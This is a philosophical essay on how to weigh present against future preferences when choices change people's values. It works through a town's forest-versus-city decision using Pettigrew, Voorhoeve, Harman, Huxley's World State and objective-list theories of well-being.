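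His reasons for unequal weights don't apply as easily to the council. If Aneri gives less weight to a future self who won't share her values, she bears the consequences herself, and we might admire her for standing by her beliefs. But the council would be imposing the consequences on other people if it gave less weight to city-dwellers because they won't share its tastes. An official who gave some of today's citizens less say because they disliked woods would be abusing his position. Giving the residents extra weight requires a different reason, such as the forty years of building they will have to live through.

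Averaging also causes trouble when the number of people isn't fixed. Suppose the council gives present residents a weight of 0.2 and divides the rest equally among the future city-dwellers, who would all rate the city at 10. The city scores 8.4 and beats the forest. Now suppose the plan also includes a suburb for an equal number of people, who would rate the city at 8. The average rating among future residents falls to 9, and the city's score falls to 7.6. Averaging now favors keeping the forest, although the suburb would harm nobody and everyone in it would be glad to live there.

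The council could avoid this by adding up the ratings, but then a large enough population would outweigh anything the residents wanted. Even on the debit view, the suburb's satisfied preferences wouldn't count against the city.

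## Looking for a deeper preference that does not change

If today's residents and the future city-dwellers wanted the same thing at some deeper level, the council could ask which future would give people more of it, instead of weighing one group against the other. Some economists think such a common standard always exists, because people's basic tastes never change. Other writers look for it in people's preferences about which preferences to have, or in what people would want if they knew all the facts and thought clearly.

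### Basic tastes that stay the same

Stigler and Becker (1977) take the title of their paper, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, from an old Latin saying that tells us not to dispute about tastes. They think arguing about tastes is as pointless as arguing about the Rocky Mountains, because tastes will be the same next year and are much the same for everyone. Most people instead take the saying to mean that an argument has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste.

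People come to like new things, and Stigler and Becker need to explain this without saying that preferences change. They suggest that people use goods, together with time and skill, to produce the things they really want. A music lover wants musical appreciation, which she produces by listening. Listening also makes her more skilled, so she gets more appreciation from each later hour. Because appreciation now takes her less time, she consumes more of it, much as she might buy more bread if the price fell. The economist Alfred Marshall had said that hearing good music tends to strengthen the taste for it, but Stigler and Becker hold that the taste stays the same and only the price of appreciation changes.

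A heroin user wants euphoria, but each dose reduces his capacity for it, so he later needs more heroin to get the same effect. If he won't give up much euphoria even when it takes more heroin to produce, he will take more and more of the drug while getting less of what he wants. Stigler and Becker think that even fashion, which looks like the plainest case of changing taste, comes from a constant desire for social distinction, which a style stops providing once everyone has it.

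In the town, residents and city-dwellers might both want beauty, and over the years each group would get better at finding it in their own surroundings, whether trees or streets. The 8 and the 10 on the diagonal would then be amounts of the same thing, so the council could compare them without asking whether the two groups use the same scale. It should then build the city, because 10 is the larger amount.

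Stigler and Becker assume, without claiming to have proved it, that tastes are fixed. They argue that economists explain more this way, because anyone can invent a change in taste to account for any behaviour. That is a good reason for an economist to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. The assumption is also common. Dietrich and List (2011) say that standard models of rational choice leave no room for genuine preference change. But the council could have a model that correctly predicts how many hours people will spend in the woods and still not know what those people care about. The woman who moved away, for example, isn't using the forest to produce beauty for herself.

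Finding a constant taste is also too easy if we describe it vaguely. When a monk becomes a gambler, we can say he wanted fulfilment throughout. But "fulfilment" then means little more than getting whatever he wants at the time, and what he wants has changed.

For simple pleasures, Pettigrew accepts that there is a deeper preference that does not change. Suppose a friend offers on Monday to bring you ice cream on Friday. You prefer lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays, so you should ask for chocolate. You want the pleasure of eating on both days, and only the flavour that provides it changes. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, once asked why he would want to learn to like it, since he would then end up eating it. We recognise this as a joke because we know he would enjoy the broccoli by then.

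It is harder to say what Aneri would want both before and after she joined the police. Pettigrew thinks the most natural suggestion is that she always wants to be in situations she approves of at the time. She could then choose between careers by scoring each moment of a career by how far it would give her what she wanted at that moment, and adding up the scores. In effect, she would be using the diagonal again at each moment.

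Pettigrew thinks this method gives the wrong result for Chinara, who is considering writing a novel. While she writes, she will care a great deal about having written a book and very little about the writing itself. Once the book is published, she will no longer care about having written it. She will never have what she wants at the time she wants it, so the method implies that she should not start. But it is surely reasonable for her to work towards something that matters to her while she does the work.

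The method also makes it too easy for people to abandon their values. Under it, Aneri should join the police however much the job would change her, as long as it would suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. Pettigrew wonders what it would mean to value something if one were happy to do anything that offered this sort of gain.

### Preferences about what to prefer

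People often have second-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt is the best-known writer on them. Pettigrew imagines Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity. If he spends more time with his friend Gail, who strikes the right balance, his values will gradually move towards hers. Giang should presumably see more of Gail, because his second-order preference favours the change.

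In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve draws on Frankfurt to argue that wanting to keep a commitment is part of having it. Someone committed to ending world poverty wants it to end and wants to go on wanting that. An artist wants to keep and develop her appreciation of art. A loving partner wants to share his life with someone and see them do well, and will take steps to strengthen those desires if they weaken.

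To show how much this matters, Voorhoeve imagines a person who doesn't care what he values. He could still want many things, but he would have no such commitments and would never try to give his life a direction. Someone who judged possible preferences only by how easy they were to satisfy would have much the same problem. Arneson could take his pill without hesitation only if he were like this and saw his love for Sam as something he could exchange for a more convenient desire.

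This doesn't apply to every strong preference. A man may be hopelessly in love and wish he weren't. Voorhoeve can say that the man isn't committed to his love, however strongly he feels it.

Pettigrew has two doubts about letting second-order preferences decide. One is that they often change along with the preferences they are about. A woman who would rather not have children may be glad that she feels this way, but if she became a mother, she might be equally glad to prefer motherhood. So she would have to choose between two second-order preferences. She could ask which of them she would prefer to have, but that preference might change too, and few people have thought about their preferences at any higher level.

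Pettigrew also sees no reason why second-order preferences should always take priority. Someone who enjoys talent shows on television may wish he preferred Handel, and may also dislike himself for being a snob. He could resolve the conflict by learning to prefer Handel or by accepting his taste for talent shows. Pettigrew compares this to believing that the temperature is below 15°C while denying that it is below 30°C, where the inconsistency doesn't show which opinion to give up.

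Voorhoeve's account of commitment partly resolves this second doubt. A second-order preference seems to deserve respect when it belongs to a real commitment, and the snob's wish to enjoy Handel may not belong to one. The first doubt is more serious, because people can lose one commitment and gain another.

### The artist and the banker

Voorhoeve distinguishes a person's limited preferences, which rank situations with her own outlook held fixed, from her extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and an outlook. Two gourmets may enjoy the same dishes and so have the same limited preferences about dinner. But their extended preferences differ if one would gladly trade her love of food for a love of music and the other would not. Conversely, two hedonists who rank every life by the pleasure it contains have the same extended preferences, even if one enjoys only music and the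 other only food.

Voorhoeve points out that a change in limited preferences alone causes no difficulty. Suppose a hedonist plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by the time her birthday comes she prefers steak. She can ask which would give her more pleasure, eating fish when she prefers fish or eating steak when she prefers steak. Her answer will be the same before and after her taste changes. So a hedonist has the unchanging standard that Stigler and Becker attribute to everyone.

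In Voorhoeve's example, Paul's extended preferences, which rank combinations of a life and an outlook, would change with his outlook. Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would acquire a banker's outlook, and then have a successful career in banking. Voorhoeve measures Paul's extended preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. By Paul's present outlook, the worst combination is being a struggling artist with a banker's outlook, and the best is being a successful artist with an artist's outlook. He rates his present life at 0.8, which means he would be indifferent between keeping it and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of the best combination and a 20% chance of the worst.

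Paul rates being a successful banker with a banker's outlook at only 0.3, because he thinks a life devoted to art is better than one without it, however successful. But if he became that banker, he would rate the same life at 1, the best possible.

| Outlook used to judge | Struggling artist with an artist's outlook | Successful banker with a banker's outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Artist's | 0.8 | 0.3 |
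| Banker's | less than 1 | 1 |

Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has coerced or oppressed Paul or damaged his ability to think, and that Paul would not object to how the change comes about, whichever outlook he held. He also assumes that all these preferences are the ones Paul would have after calm, clear and fully informed deliberation.

If we judge each life by the outlook Paul would have while living it, business school raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. But Paul the artist thinks it would make him worse off. A government that measured welfare this way would regard helping him become a banker as better for him than helping him keep his love of art, as long as a banker's preferences would be easier for him to satisfy. It would ignore his interest in deciding what he will care about.

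If we judge both lives by his present outlook, business school lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. Suppose he goes anyway, and someone later offers to turn him back into an artist. Judged by his original outlook, accepting would improve his life, but Paul the banker would refuse. It seems wrong to insist that he is badly off because he fails to meet a standard he no longer accepts.

The gain from 0.8 to 1 depends partly on Voorhoeve's scale, which gives each outlook's best combination a 1 and its worst a 0. Pettigrew rejects this method for comparing different selves. If we halved the banker's ratings, his life would score only 0.5, and Paul should remain an artist by both ways of judging. But they would conflict again over any career that he would come to like enough. And on any scale, whether Paul was an artist or a banker, he would refuse to switch to the other career.

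Averaging the two outlooks has both faults. Suppose Paul has an artist's outlook for thirty years and a banker's for ten, and we weight each outlook by how long he has it. His life as a successful banker scores 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475. Going back to being a struggling artist with an artist's outlook scores at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, even if Paul the banker rates that life at 0. By this average, it would be better to change him back, although he may think nothing worse could happen to him. Voorhoeve gives a milder example, in which evening classes in art appreciation count as good for Paul even though he sees no value in them.

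If Paul is an artist for ten years and a banker for thirty, his life as a banker scores 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. What the young artist wants to become now has little effect on the average. If we give the artist's outlook any weight after Paul has lost it, we judge him by values he no longer holds, but any weight we give the banker's outlook reduces the artist's say over his own future. Other weights, including Pettigrew's, only change how much of each fault we get.

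Voorhoeve concludes that a public standard of welfare should use a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise. He shows that no way of averaging the two outlooks avoids both faults, but not that a compromise is as bad as the extremes. Someone choosing on Paul's behalf might reasonably accept a little of each fault to avoid having all of one.

The town's grid already contains extended preferences, because its numbers are ratings of whole futures, including the tastes people would have in them. If the council asked the residents which outlook they want the town to have, it would probably get the same answer.

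### Does everyone share the same extended preferences?

Paul's problem would disappear if the artist and the banker agreed about which combination of career and outlook was best. Harsanyi thought that, ultimately, everyone has the same extended preferences. If he was right, anyone who measures well-being by preferences could use a single ranking to compare different people's lives.

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) explains the idea with two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Each may also have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with her tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. If everyone ranked these alternatives the same way, we could use the ranking to say which person was better off.

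One objection is that such preferences make no sense, because Makena could not possibly be Laurence. This troubles Greaves and Lederman less than it does some philosophers. We can sensibly say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, and people prefer many things they cannot choose, as when someone ill would prefer to be healthy. The objection also doesn't affect Paul's case much, since he would still be Paul if he became a banker.

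But Greaves and Lederman deny that everyone's extended preferences agree, at least if being rational and fully informed means only reasoning properly and knowing the ordinary facts. This is hard to dispute, since Paul could know everything about banking and a banker everything about art, and each could still prefer his own life and outlook to the other's.

Even if we set aside the problem of combining different people's rankings, they argue that a theory of well-being based on extended preferences must have one of three flaws. It fails to respect people's preferences about their own lives, or it leaves a huge number of lives that we can't compare, or it makes the connection between preferences and well-being holistic and ungrounded, which they find deeply unattractive. Judging each of Paul's careers by the outlook he would have in it has something like the first flaw, because it ranks banking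 above art for a man who prefers art.

Greaves and Lederman object to using extended preferences as the basis for comparing different people's well-being. A defender can reply that extended preferences are still useful for other purposes. Giang, for example, only wants to know whether to see more of Gail, and his own extended preferences can help him decide.

### What people would want if they knew more

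Nearly everyone who bases well-being on preferences appeals to idealised preferences of some kind, because people make mistakes. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A when the diamond is in box B. If you know where the diamond is, giving Fred box A doesn't help him.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied this idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that the designers of a very powerful AI system should have it aim for what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The system would follow these wishes where they converged. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies that these are the wishes of people who exist now. It suggests that under these conditions nearly all of us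 might want not to be turned into paperclips, but allows that we might not agree about everything.

For the town, this would be a refined version of the present-standard view. The city-dwellers don't exist yet, so their love of the city would count only if today's residents would want it to count after learning more and thinking longer.

The proposal also relies on second-order preferences, since it refers to the people we wished we were. This makes it vulnerable to Paul's problem. As an artist, he may wish he were more devoted to art, and as a banker, he may wish he were more competitive. If each became more like the person he wished he was, they would disagree even more. Yudkowsky also wanted the method for working out our wishes to be one we would wish for, but the artist and the banker might not agree on one either.

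*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a modern computer scientist. The scientist wants to know whether a large random board could end up completely empty in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid turn on and off by fixed rules. It isn't obvious that more knowledge and faster thinking would lead them to want the same things.

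Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that the hunter and the scientist differ mainly because of what they know and how they grew up, and the proposal changes both. They may be right, in which case people would agree about more than their current views suggest, but nobody knows how much more. In the town, everyone would presumably agree about clean water and a fire brigade, but that wouldn't help the council choose between the forest and the city.

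Bykvist thinks that idealising preferences either fails to produce agreement or makes the preferences redundant. If idealising means giving people all the ordinary facts and correcting their reasoning, what they want will still depend on their characters, which may differ greatly between the lives they could lead. Telling them how their attitudes would change can remove the disagreement when a preference is conditional, as the bachelor's was, but not when it expresses an ideal.

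We could guarantee agreement by defining ideal preferences as those a person would have if she knew everything about what is worth wanting and cared about nothing else. The artist and the banker would then have the same ideal preferences. But we would have to know what is worth wanting to work out what those preferences were, and then we wouldn't need to consult them. Bykvist calls them an idle wheel. For the same reason, Greaves and Lederman don't take rationality to require a person to find a life spent counting blades of grass worthless. If it did, some other theory of well-being would be determining what is good for her.

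Ideal preferences of this kind couldn't even break a tie between two futures. Some philosophers think a good life must be both worth wanting and welcome to the person who leads it, and they may let her preferences decide between lives that are equally worth wanting. But if the forest and the city were equally worth wanting, residents with these ideal preferences would be indifferent between them.

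There are intermediate versions. According to Greaves and Lederman, some theorists correct a person's beliefs and reasoning but keep her fundamental values fixed, while others let those values change if she would have the new ones under ideal conditions. If the values are fixed, Paul keeps his artist's values, so we are still judging by his present outlook. If they can change, we need a reason to trust the new values more than the old ones. Pettigrew doubts that we can make sense of the claim that reflection improves already rational values, because we would have to decide whether to judge the improvement by the old values or the new ones, which is the same choice we faced with the artist and the banker.

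The best defence of idealised preferences is that they correct people's mistakes, even if people still disagree afterwards. Suppose the residents gave the city a 2 only because they thought all cities were filthy, and would give it a 5 if they knew better. The council should use the 5. On Pettigrew's method, the city would then score 10 − 5w, where w is the weight of the people choosing now, so the forest would win only if w was more than 2/5, rather than 1/4 as before. But the numbers in the town's grid already allow for mistakes like this, and the two groups still disagree. Anyone who thinks one group is wrong has to argue that the forest or the city is more worth wanting.

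## Judging preferences by what is worth wanting

Most people already think some preferences are better to have than others. A mother who learns that her son enjoys tormenting cats wants him to stop enjoying it, and she would still want that if he could satisfy the urge with lifelike toys and never hurt an animal. Objectivists extend this thought to all preferences. They hold that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, no matter who wants them, so everyone at a given standpoint can be mistaken. If they are right, the council can ask whether a forest or a city is more worth loving, rather than having to choose a row of the grid.

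### A society in which everyone gets what they want

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a World State that grows embryos in bottles, sorts them into castes and trains the children to like what their caste will get. In an early scene, nurses let babies crawl towards books and roses, then frighten them with sirens and electric shocks until they hate both. The director of the nursery says the state once taught the lower castes to love flowers so that they would pay to travel to the country, but this did not keep factories busy. The state now teaches them to hate the country but love country sports, which need equipment as well as transport.

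Adults in the World State have steady work, casual sex and soma, a drug that calms them without a hangover. If they would rate their lives at 11, the diagonal view ranks the World State above both the forest and the city. The World State also does very well on the debit view, because its citizens have so few frustrated preferences. On the present-standard view we should avoid it, but only because we dislike it, and its citizens could reject our way of life on the same ground.

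Part of what horrifies readers has little to do with the citizens' preferences. The state deliberately stunts the lower castes before birth, and it conditions children who can't resist. To test objectivism, suppose people drifted into the same tastes over two centuries, without castes or conditioning, and now think clearly and enjoy themselves. They have no lasting attachments, and nobody reads or wonders about anything. An objectivist would still call this a poor future, because love and knowledge are worth having and these people have neither. A reader who no longer objects to it was objecting to the injustice or manipulation.

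Huxley gives the World State an intelligent defender, the Controller Mustapha Mond, who has read Shakespeare and gave up a promising career in physics. Mond suppresses a biology paper he admires because it might lead people to think life has a purpose beyond contentment, such as expanding knowledge. He knows what his citizens are missing and thinks stability is worth the loss. More information wouldn't change his mind, so anyone who thinks he is wrong has to say he values the wrong things.

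### What is wrong with plastic trees?

Martin Krieger, a planning scholar, asked "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?" in the title of a 1973 article in *Science*, and guessed that the answer was very little. He argued that people learn to want rare natural places, much as they learn other tastes, and that public policy can influence what they learn. In a passage quoted in *When Values Conflict*, he suggested teaching people to want "environments that are likely to be available at low cost". Plastic trees could then give most people the feeling of experiencing nature. Krieger was also concerned about fairness, since money spent on preserving scenery for those who already enjoy it can't be spent on people with more urgent needs.

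He was recommending preferences that take few resources to satisfy. Suppose the town replaced its forest with a plastic grove and taught its children to love it, so that they rated life there at 9. The grove would score 9 on the diagonal, compared with 8 for the forest, and would need no pruning. Nobody would be deceived, since the children would know that the trees were plastic.

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe replied to Krieger in "Ways Not to Think about Plastic Trees" (1974). Los Angeles County had recently installed more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along a road. Tribe criticized a style of policy analysis that treats satisfying human wants as the only reason to protect anything. He argued that, on this view, nothing is wrong with plastic trees once people want them. In his chapter for *When Values Conflict*, he remarked that few people express this attitude as openly as Krieger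 did but that it is common, citing the artificial turf around swimming pools.

Tribe also thought that the arguments people use can change their preferences. Many people who defend a wild valley feel that they owe it something, but they talk about recreation and tourism because officials listen to those arguments. Tribe thought that arguing this way would gradually weaken the sense of obligation that had made them defend the valley. He wanted the law to begin from obligations to nature, and perhaps to recognise rights for natural objects. But he didn't offer a fixed code, because he expected people's principles to develop as they lived by them.

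The philosopher Mark Sagoff replied to Tribe that a nation should keep its wild places because they have come to express qualities of the nation, such as freedom, and not because trees have rights. Legal Planet's *Plastic Trees Revisited* (2009) returned to the dispute when engineers were testing a synthetic tree to absorb carbon dioxide. If we value trees only for such services, we should replace them with a machine that does the job better.

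Krieger was probably right that people learn to love wilderness. In the seventeenth century William Bradford, the governor of Plymouth Colony, called the New England coast a "hideous and desolate wilderness", and few tourists would now agree. But the fact that people learned a preference doesn't settle whether its object is worth wanting. People also learn arithmetic and fairness, and it doesn't follow that these are worth no more than whatever else we might have taught them.

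Tribe's position doesn't show that people in the plastic town would live badly. The council would still have to weigh any obligation to the forest against how well people would live.

### Must a good life also be a wanted one?

Objective-list theories of well-being hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the standard short account. It suggests that the good things might include knowledge, developing one's abilities and awareness of true beauty, and that the bad things might include being deceived and losing one's liberty. Such theories imply that the World State's citizens are badly off in ways they will never notice.

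But people can also have everything on the list and hate it. Suppose a woman knows a lot, has loyal friends and plays the cello beautifully, but finds all of it tedious. If the list is complete and leaves out enjoyment and wanting, she has an excellent life. Similarly, if woodland life scored well on the list, it could be the best future for forest-dwellers who hated the damp and rated their lives at −6.

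Endorsement theories avoid this by requiring a good to be both worthwhile and wanted. Bykvist counts Ronald Dworkin, Stephen Darwall, Richard Kraut and Parfit among the philosophers who have proposed such theories. The bored cellist doesn't want the worthwhile things she has, and the World State's citizens want things that aren't worthwhile, so on these theories neither has a good life. Satisfying Kate's wish for a red tree near the Sydney Opera House doesn't benefit her either, unless red trees are more worthwhile than they seem.

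A strict endorsement theory implies that the cellist gains nothing from her knowledge and friends, which seems too harsh. Bykvist notes that some of these philosophers may prefer a milder version, in which endorsement is essential only for the most important parts of a person's well-being. An excellence she didn't care about could then still do her some good.

### A list that people with different outlooks can accept

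The case of Paul, who would prefer art if he became an artist and banking if he became a banker, also led Voorhoeve to a list, but for a different reason. Voorhoeve wants a public standard of welfare for a society whose members reasonably disagree about how to live. The standard should reflect what each person wants for herself as far as it reasonably can, and it shouldn't declare any one view of the good life superior. Arneson had argued that preference satisfaction meets both requirements best, because it treats the good as an empty basket that each person fills with whatever she values on reflection.

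Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Voorhoeve proposes instead to list goods that people with different values can all recognise as important. Broad goods, such as developing one's capacities, having the life one wants with family and friends, and succeeding in one's main endeavours, leave room for different ways of life. The list also includes more specific goods, such as health, leisure and wealth, and the conditions that enable people to keep or develop the tastes, values and aims they want to have. Helping Paul remain an artist would therefore count as a benefit to him, even if a banker's preferences would be easier to satisfy.

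Critics usually object that one list with one set of weights can't fully respect what each person thinks about her own life. Voorhoeve replies that they assume some other standard could. Paul's case showed that preference satisfaction can't fully respect this either.

This is a fair reply, but the weights matter a great deal, and Paul the artist and Paul the banker could disagree about them even if they agreed on every item. Suppose the artist scores 8 for developing his capacities and 2 for wealth, and the banker scores 5 and 9. With equal weights, the banker is better off, by 7 to 5. If developing his capacities counts three times as much as wealth, the artist is better off, by 6.5 to 6.

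The list also depends on whose recognition counts. Citizens of the World State would approve of health and leisure, but they find the word "mother" obscene, and most of them have no wish to develop their capacities. If they also had to accept the list, it would lose the items on which their society does badly. So the proposal works best for the kind of society Voorhoeve has in mind, where people with different outlooks already live together. It helps less in choosing between futures that would each produce people of one kind.

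### Putting a moral ranking into the calculation

Economists usually evaluate policies with a social welfare function, which combines everyone's utilities into one number. *Introducing Virtue Ethics into Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences* (Bhatt, Ogaki and Yaguchi, 2017) adds a second function that ranks the preferences themselves. In its everyday example, a child carefully weighs the costs of addiction and decides to smoke, but her parents may still think she shouldn't become someone who wants cigarettes.

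Earlier economists had looked for a standard that stays fixed when preferences change. In 1978 Robert Pollak proposed using a person's "unconditional" preferences, which don't depend on the variables that a policy might alter. But as Bhatt and Ogaki explain in a later version of the paper with the same title, such a standard measures only welfare. We can't use it to show that patience is better than impatience, or kindness better than spite.

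The method has three parts. W is the welfare function, based on utilities that don't change with the policy. M is the moral evaluation function, which shows how close people's preferences come to some standard of virtue. The social objective S combines the two, and in the paper's simulation it takes this form:

S = (M − M₀)^α × (W − W₀)^(1 − α)

M₀ and W₀ are the worst possible values of M and W, and α is the weight given to virtue, from 0 to 1.

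In the simulation, a parent divides her income between her own consumption, spending on her child during childhood, and a bequest. The more the child consumes when young, the less patient he becomes. Patience means his discount factor β, the weight he gives to the next period's utility compared with this period's. Bhatt and colleagues treat β = 1 as perfect patience and set M = −(β − 1)², so larger departures from 1 count as morally worse. A tax on bequests gives the parent a reason to spend more on the child early, which makes him less patient.

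Bhatt and colleagues compared tax rates from −50% to 50% in steps of five percentage points. If only welfare counted, the best rate was 20%. With α at 0.01 it was lower but still positive, and with enough weight on virtue it fell to zero. In a second model, of addiction, the tax that maximises welfare is zero if there is no harm to others, but any weight on the virtue of avoiding addiction justifies a tax under most reasonable assumptions. They conclude that bringing virtue into economics doesn't always call for more government intervention.

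That conclusion is sound. The bequest model also shows that a government which cares only about welfare can shape character, since its 20% tax makes the child less patient. But the numbers come from assumed functions, not from data about families. According to an earlier version, *A Reformulation of Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences*, maximising welfare may miss the socially desirable outcome if a society values virtue. This is nearly true by definition, because the method counts virtue as part of what makes an outcome desirable. The method doesn't settle whether patience deserves the weight it is given.

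In the town example, let W be the ratings on the diagonal, 8 for the forest and 10 for the city. Suppose the council gives a love of forests a moral score of 6 and a love of cities a 4. If the worst possible moral score and welfare are both 0, the forest wins when α is more than about 0.36. If the worst possible welfare is −100 instead, the welfare terms become 108 and 110, which are proportionally much closer, and the forest wins when α is more than about 0.04. So we can't judge how much a weight of 0.01 or 0.3 matters without knowing the worst possible welfare.

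The method can also recommend something that nobody wants. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved that any evaluation that doesn't rest purely on welfare will sometimes rank one option above another that everyone prefers. Bhatt and colleagues accept this consequence. Under their weaker rule, an option that everyone strictly prefers is better unless it is worse in some other ethically relevant way. An objectivist should accept the consequence too, since otherwise she couldn't criticise a World State that everyone preferred.

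### Who draws up the list?

Mond has a list too, with stability at the top. If officials are given the job of deciding what is worth wanting, they may choose as he did and then raise a generation that agrees with them.

One safeguard is to include only what very different traditions have valued. Bhatt and colleagues cite a survey in which Dahlsgaard and others found six virtues common to eight traditions, including Confucianism, Hinduism, Islam and the philosophy of ancient Athens. The virtues were courage, justice, humanity, temperance, wisdom and transcendence. Temperance, which covers patience and self-control, was explicit in seven of the traditions and implied in Confucianism.

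This is some evidence that valuing patience isn't just a fashion among economists. But valuing temperance is far from endorsing a discount factor of exactly 1. In the bequest model, the child's patience always falls as he consumes more, so judged by M alone, the ideal childhood is one in which he consumes nothing. None of the eight traditions recommends that, and the example shows what can go wrong when a moral ranking counts only one virtue. Bhatt and colleagues avoid the result by giving welfare some weight, and a fuller moral ranking would also include a child's delight in things.

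Broad agreement is also limited because people agree most easily on general items, which help the council least. Nearly everyone values beauty and friendship, but people could find both in either future. "Old forests" would settle the matter, but a list that included them would be suspect if the people who wrote it lived beside an old forest, just as Bradford's colonists might have listed cleared fields.

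John Stuart Mill proposed separating better pleasures from worse ones by asking people who know both. In the town, this would mean asking people who have lived both beside the forest and in the city. But living in a place changes people's tastes, so a woman who has moved to the city may prefer it because her tastes have changed, rather than because she has compared the two fairly.

The residents can at least check their list against their own tastes. If it contains only things they already enjoy, they have probably just written down those tastes. The list is more credible if it includes some things they don't enjoy. For example, a woman who can't stand crowds might admit that a busy street full of strangers getting along is a fine achievement. People also agree more easily about what isn't worth wanting. Hardly anyone defends cruelty or servility as an ideal, so objective judgements may be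 good enough to rule out the World State but too rough to rank a forest against a city.

### When both futures are equally worth wanting

The council may decide that the two ways of life are equally worthwhile without meaning that they are exactly equal. If they were, any small improvement to the city, such as better drains, should make it the better choice, but many people would still be undecided. Philosophers call options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't exactly equal.

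An objective list gives no further guidance here, so someone who relies on it would let the council choose either future. Endorsement theorists also care about what people want, so it seems natural for them to let preferences break the tie. But Bykvist points out that they then have to decide which preferences to use. If marriage and single life are equally worthwhile, the unmarried person who would prefer whichever life she didn't choose gets no answer. In the town, they would favour the forest if they used the present row and the city if they used the diagonal.

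The contradiction between Bykvist's two principles also returns, even if an endorsement theorist limits World-Bound Well-Being to worthwhile lives and Dominance to lives of equal worth. Suppose marriage and single life are equally worthwhile for the woman who would be listless if she married but would prefer marriage in either case. Both limited principles apply to her, and together they still imply that marriage both is and isn't better for her.

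An endorsement theorist could answer that only the person living a life can endorse it in the way that matters. She would then hold a diagonal view with a filter. She would reject the World State and the car parks as not worth wanting, and then build the city. This improves on the simple diagonal view, but it gives today's residents no more say.

Bykvist allows that some endorsement theorists might refuse to let preferences break ties. But suppose a woman could become a teacher or a nurse, and the two jobs are equally worthwhile. Whichever she chose, she would love teaching and only like nursing. Teaching is surely better for her. It is hard to explain why without counting her preferences, and if they count for her, they should also count for someone whose preferences would change with the job.

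## Whether later approval justifies a change, and whether its cause matters

A councillor who can't rank the two ways of life may argue more simply that the council should build the city because the people who live there will be glad it did. People often reason this way about their own lives. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes an evening when she could work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day that she had, and concluded that she should work.

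Harman uses "being glad of a choice" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not one feels happy. In the town's grid, the strength of this preference is the gap between the two numbers in a row. The future city-dwellers would rate the city at 10 and the forest at 3, so they would prefer the city by 7. The future forest-dwellers would rate the forest at 8 and the city at 1, so they would prefer the forest, also by 7. The councillor's argument therefore supports the forest and the city equally.

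### Why later gladness can be reasonable and still mislead

Harman's other examples are harder than the one about the paper. In one, a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that if she does, she will love it and be glad she didn't wait, but nearly everyone would tell her to wait. In another, the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, can give him a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve and helps profoundly deaf people perceive speech. Deafness has greatly shaped the characters and friendships of the parents' deaf friends, who don't wish that doctors had changed them as babies. The parents can therefore predict that if they refuse the implant, they will love the deaf man Stevie becomes and be glad they refused. Does it follow that they should refuse?

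Later gladness sometimes proves nothing. A drug might make someone pleased with terrible decisions, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that a worthless trip had been a success. But the girl and Stevie's parents need not be confused or misinformed. Harman suggests that to justify their reasoning, they would need a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer it and that you won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge what is valuable.

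Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. If you know that tomorrow you will reasonably believe it rained in Lisbon last night, and that your evidence will be at least as good as today's, you may as well believe it now. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and whether it rained last night won't change by tomorrow.

Harman argues that reasonable preferences have no constant aim of this kind, because they depend partly on whom we love. The girl, grown up, may admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She still can't wish that her son had never been born, and Harman thinks this is entirely reasonable. But her later preference will be reasonable because she loves her son. At fourteen she has no son to love, so that preference can't guide her now.

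A case of Parfit's suggests that the point isn't limited to love. A patient will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday he should obviously choose the Sunday operation. But suppose he wakes on Sunday unable to remember whether he has had the operation. He will hope that he had the worse one on Saturday, because then it would be over. Some philosophers call this hope irrational because preferring the Saturday operation would have been foolish on Thursday. Harman replies that a preference can be reasonable on Sunday even if it was unreasonable on Thursday.

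She accepts some reasoning from future gladness. When she decides to work on her paper, the fact that working is the better option explains both why she should do it and why she will be glad she did. Her future gladness is therefore good evidence that she should work on it. Gladness isn't good evidence when something else explains it, such as love for a particular person or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

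Being gladder about a choice isn't better evidence that it was right, either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would make all of them considerably worse off. If Mary has the child, she will find it unbearable to imagine the child not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad she was prudent. If she chose the option she would be gladder about, she would have the child, because love produces stronger preferences than prudence does.

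Someone who holds the diagonal view can accept this, because that view judges a life by how much Mary would favour it if she led it, not by how strongly she would prefer it to the other one. She could well favour her life less with five children than with four.

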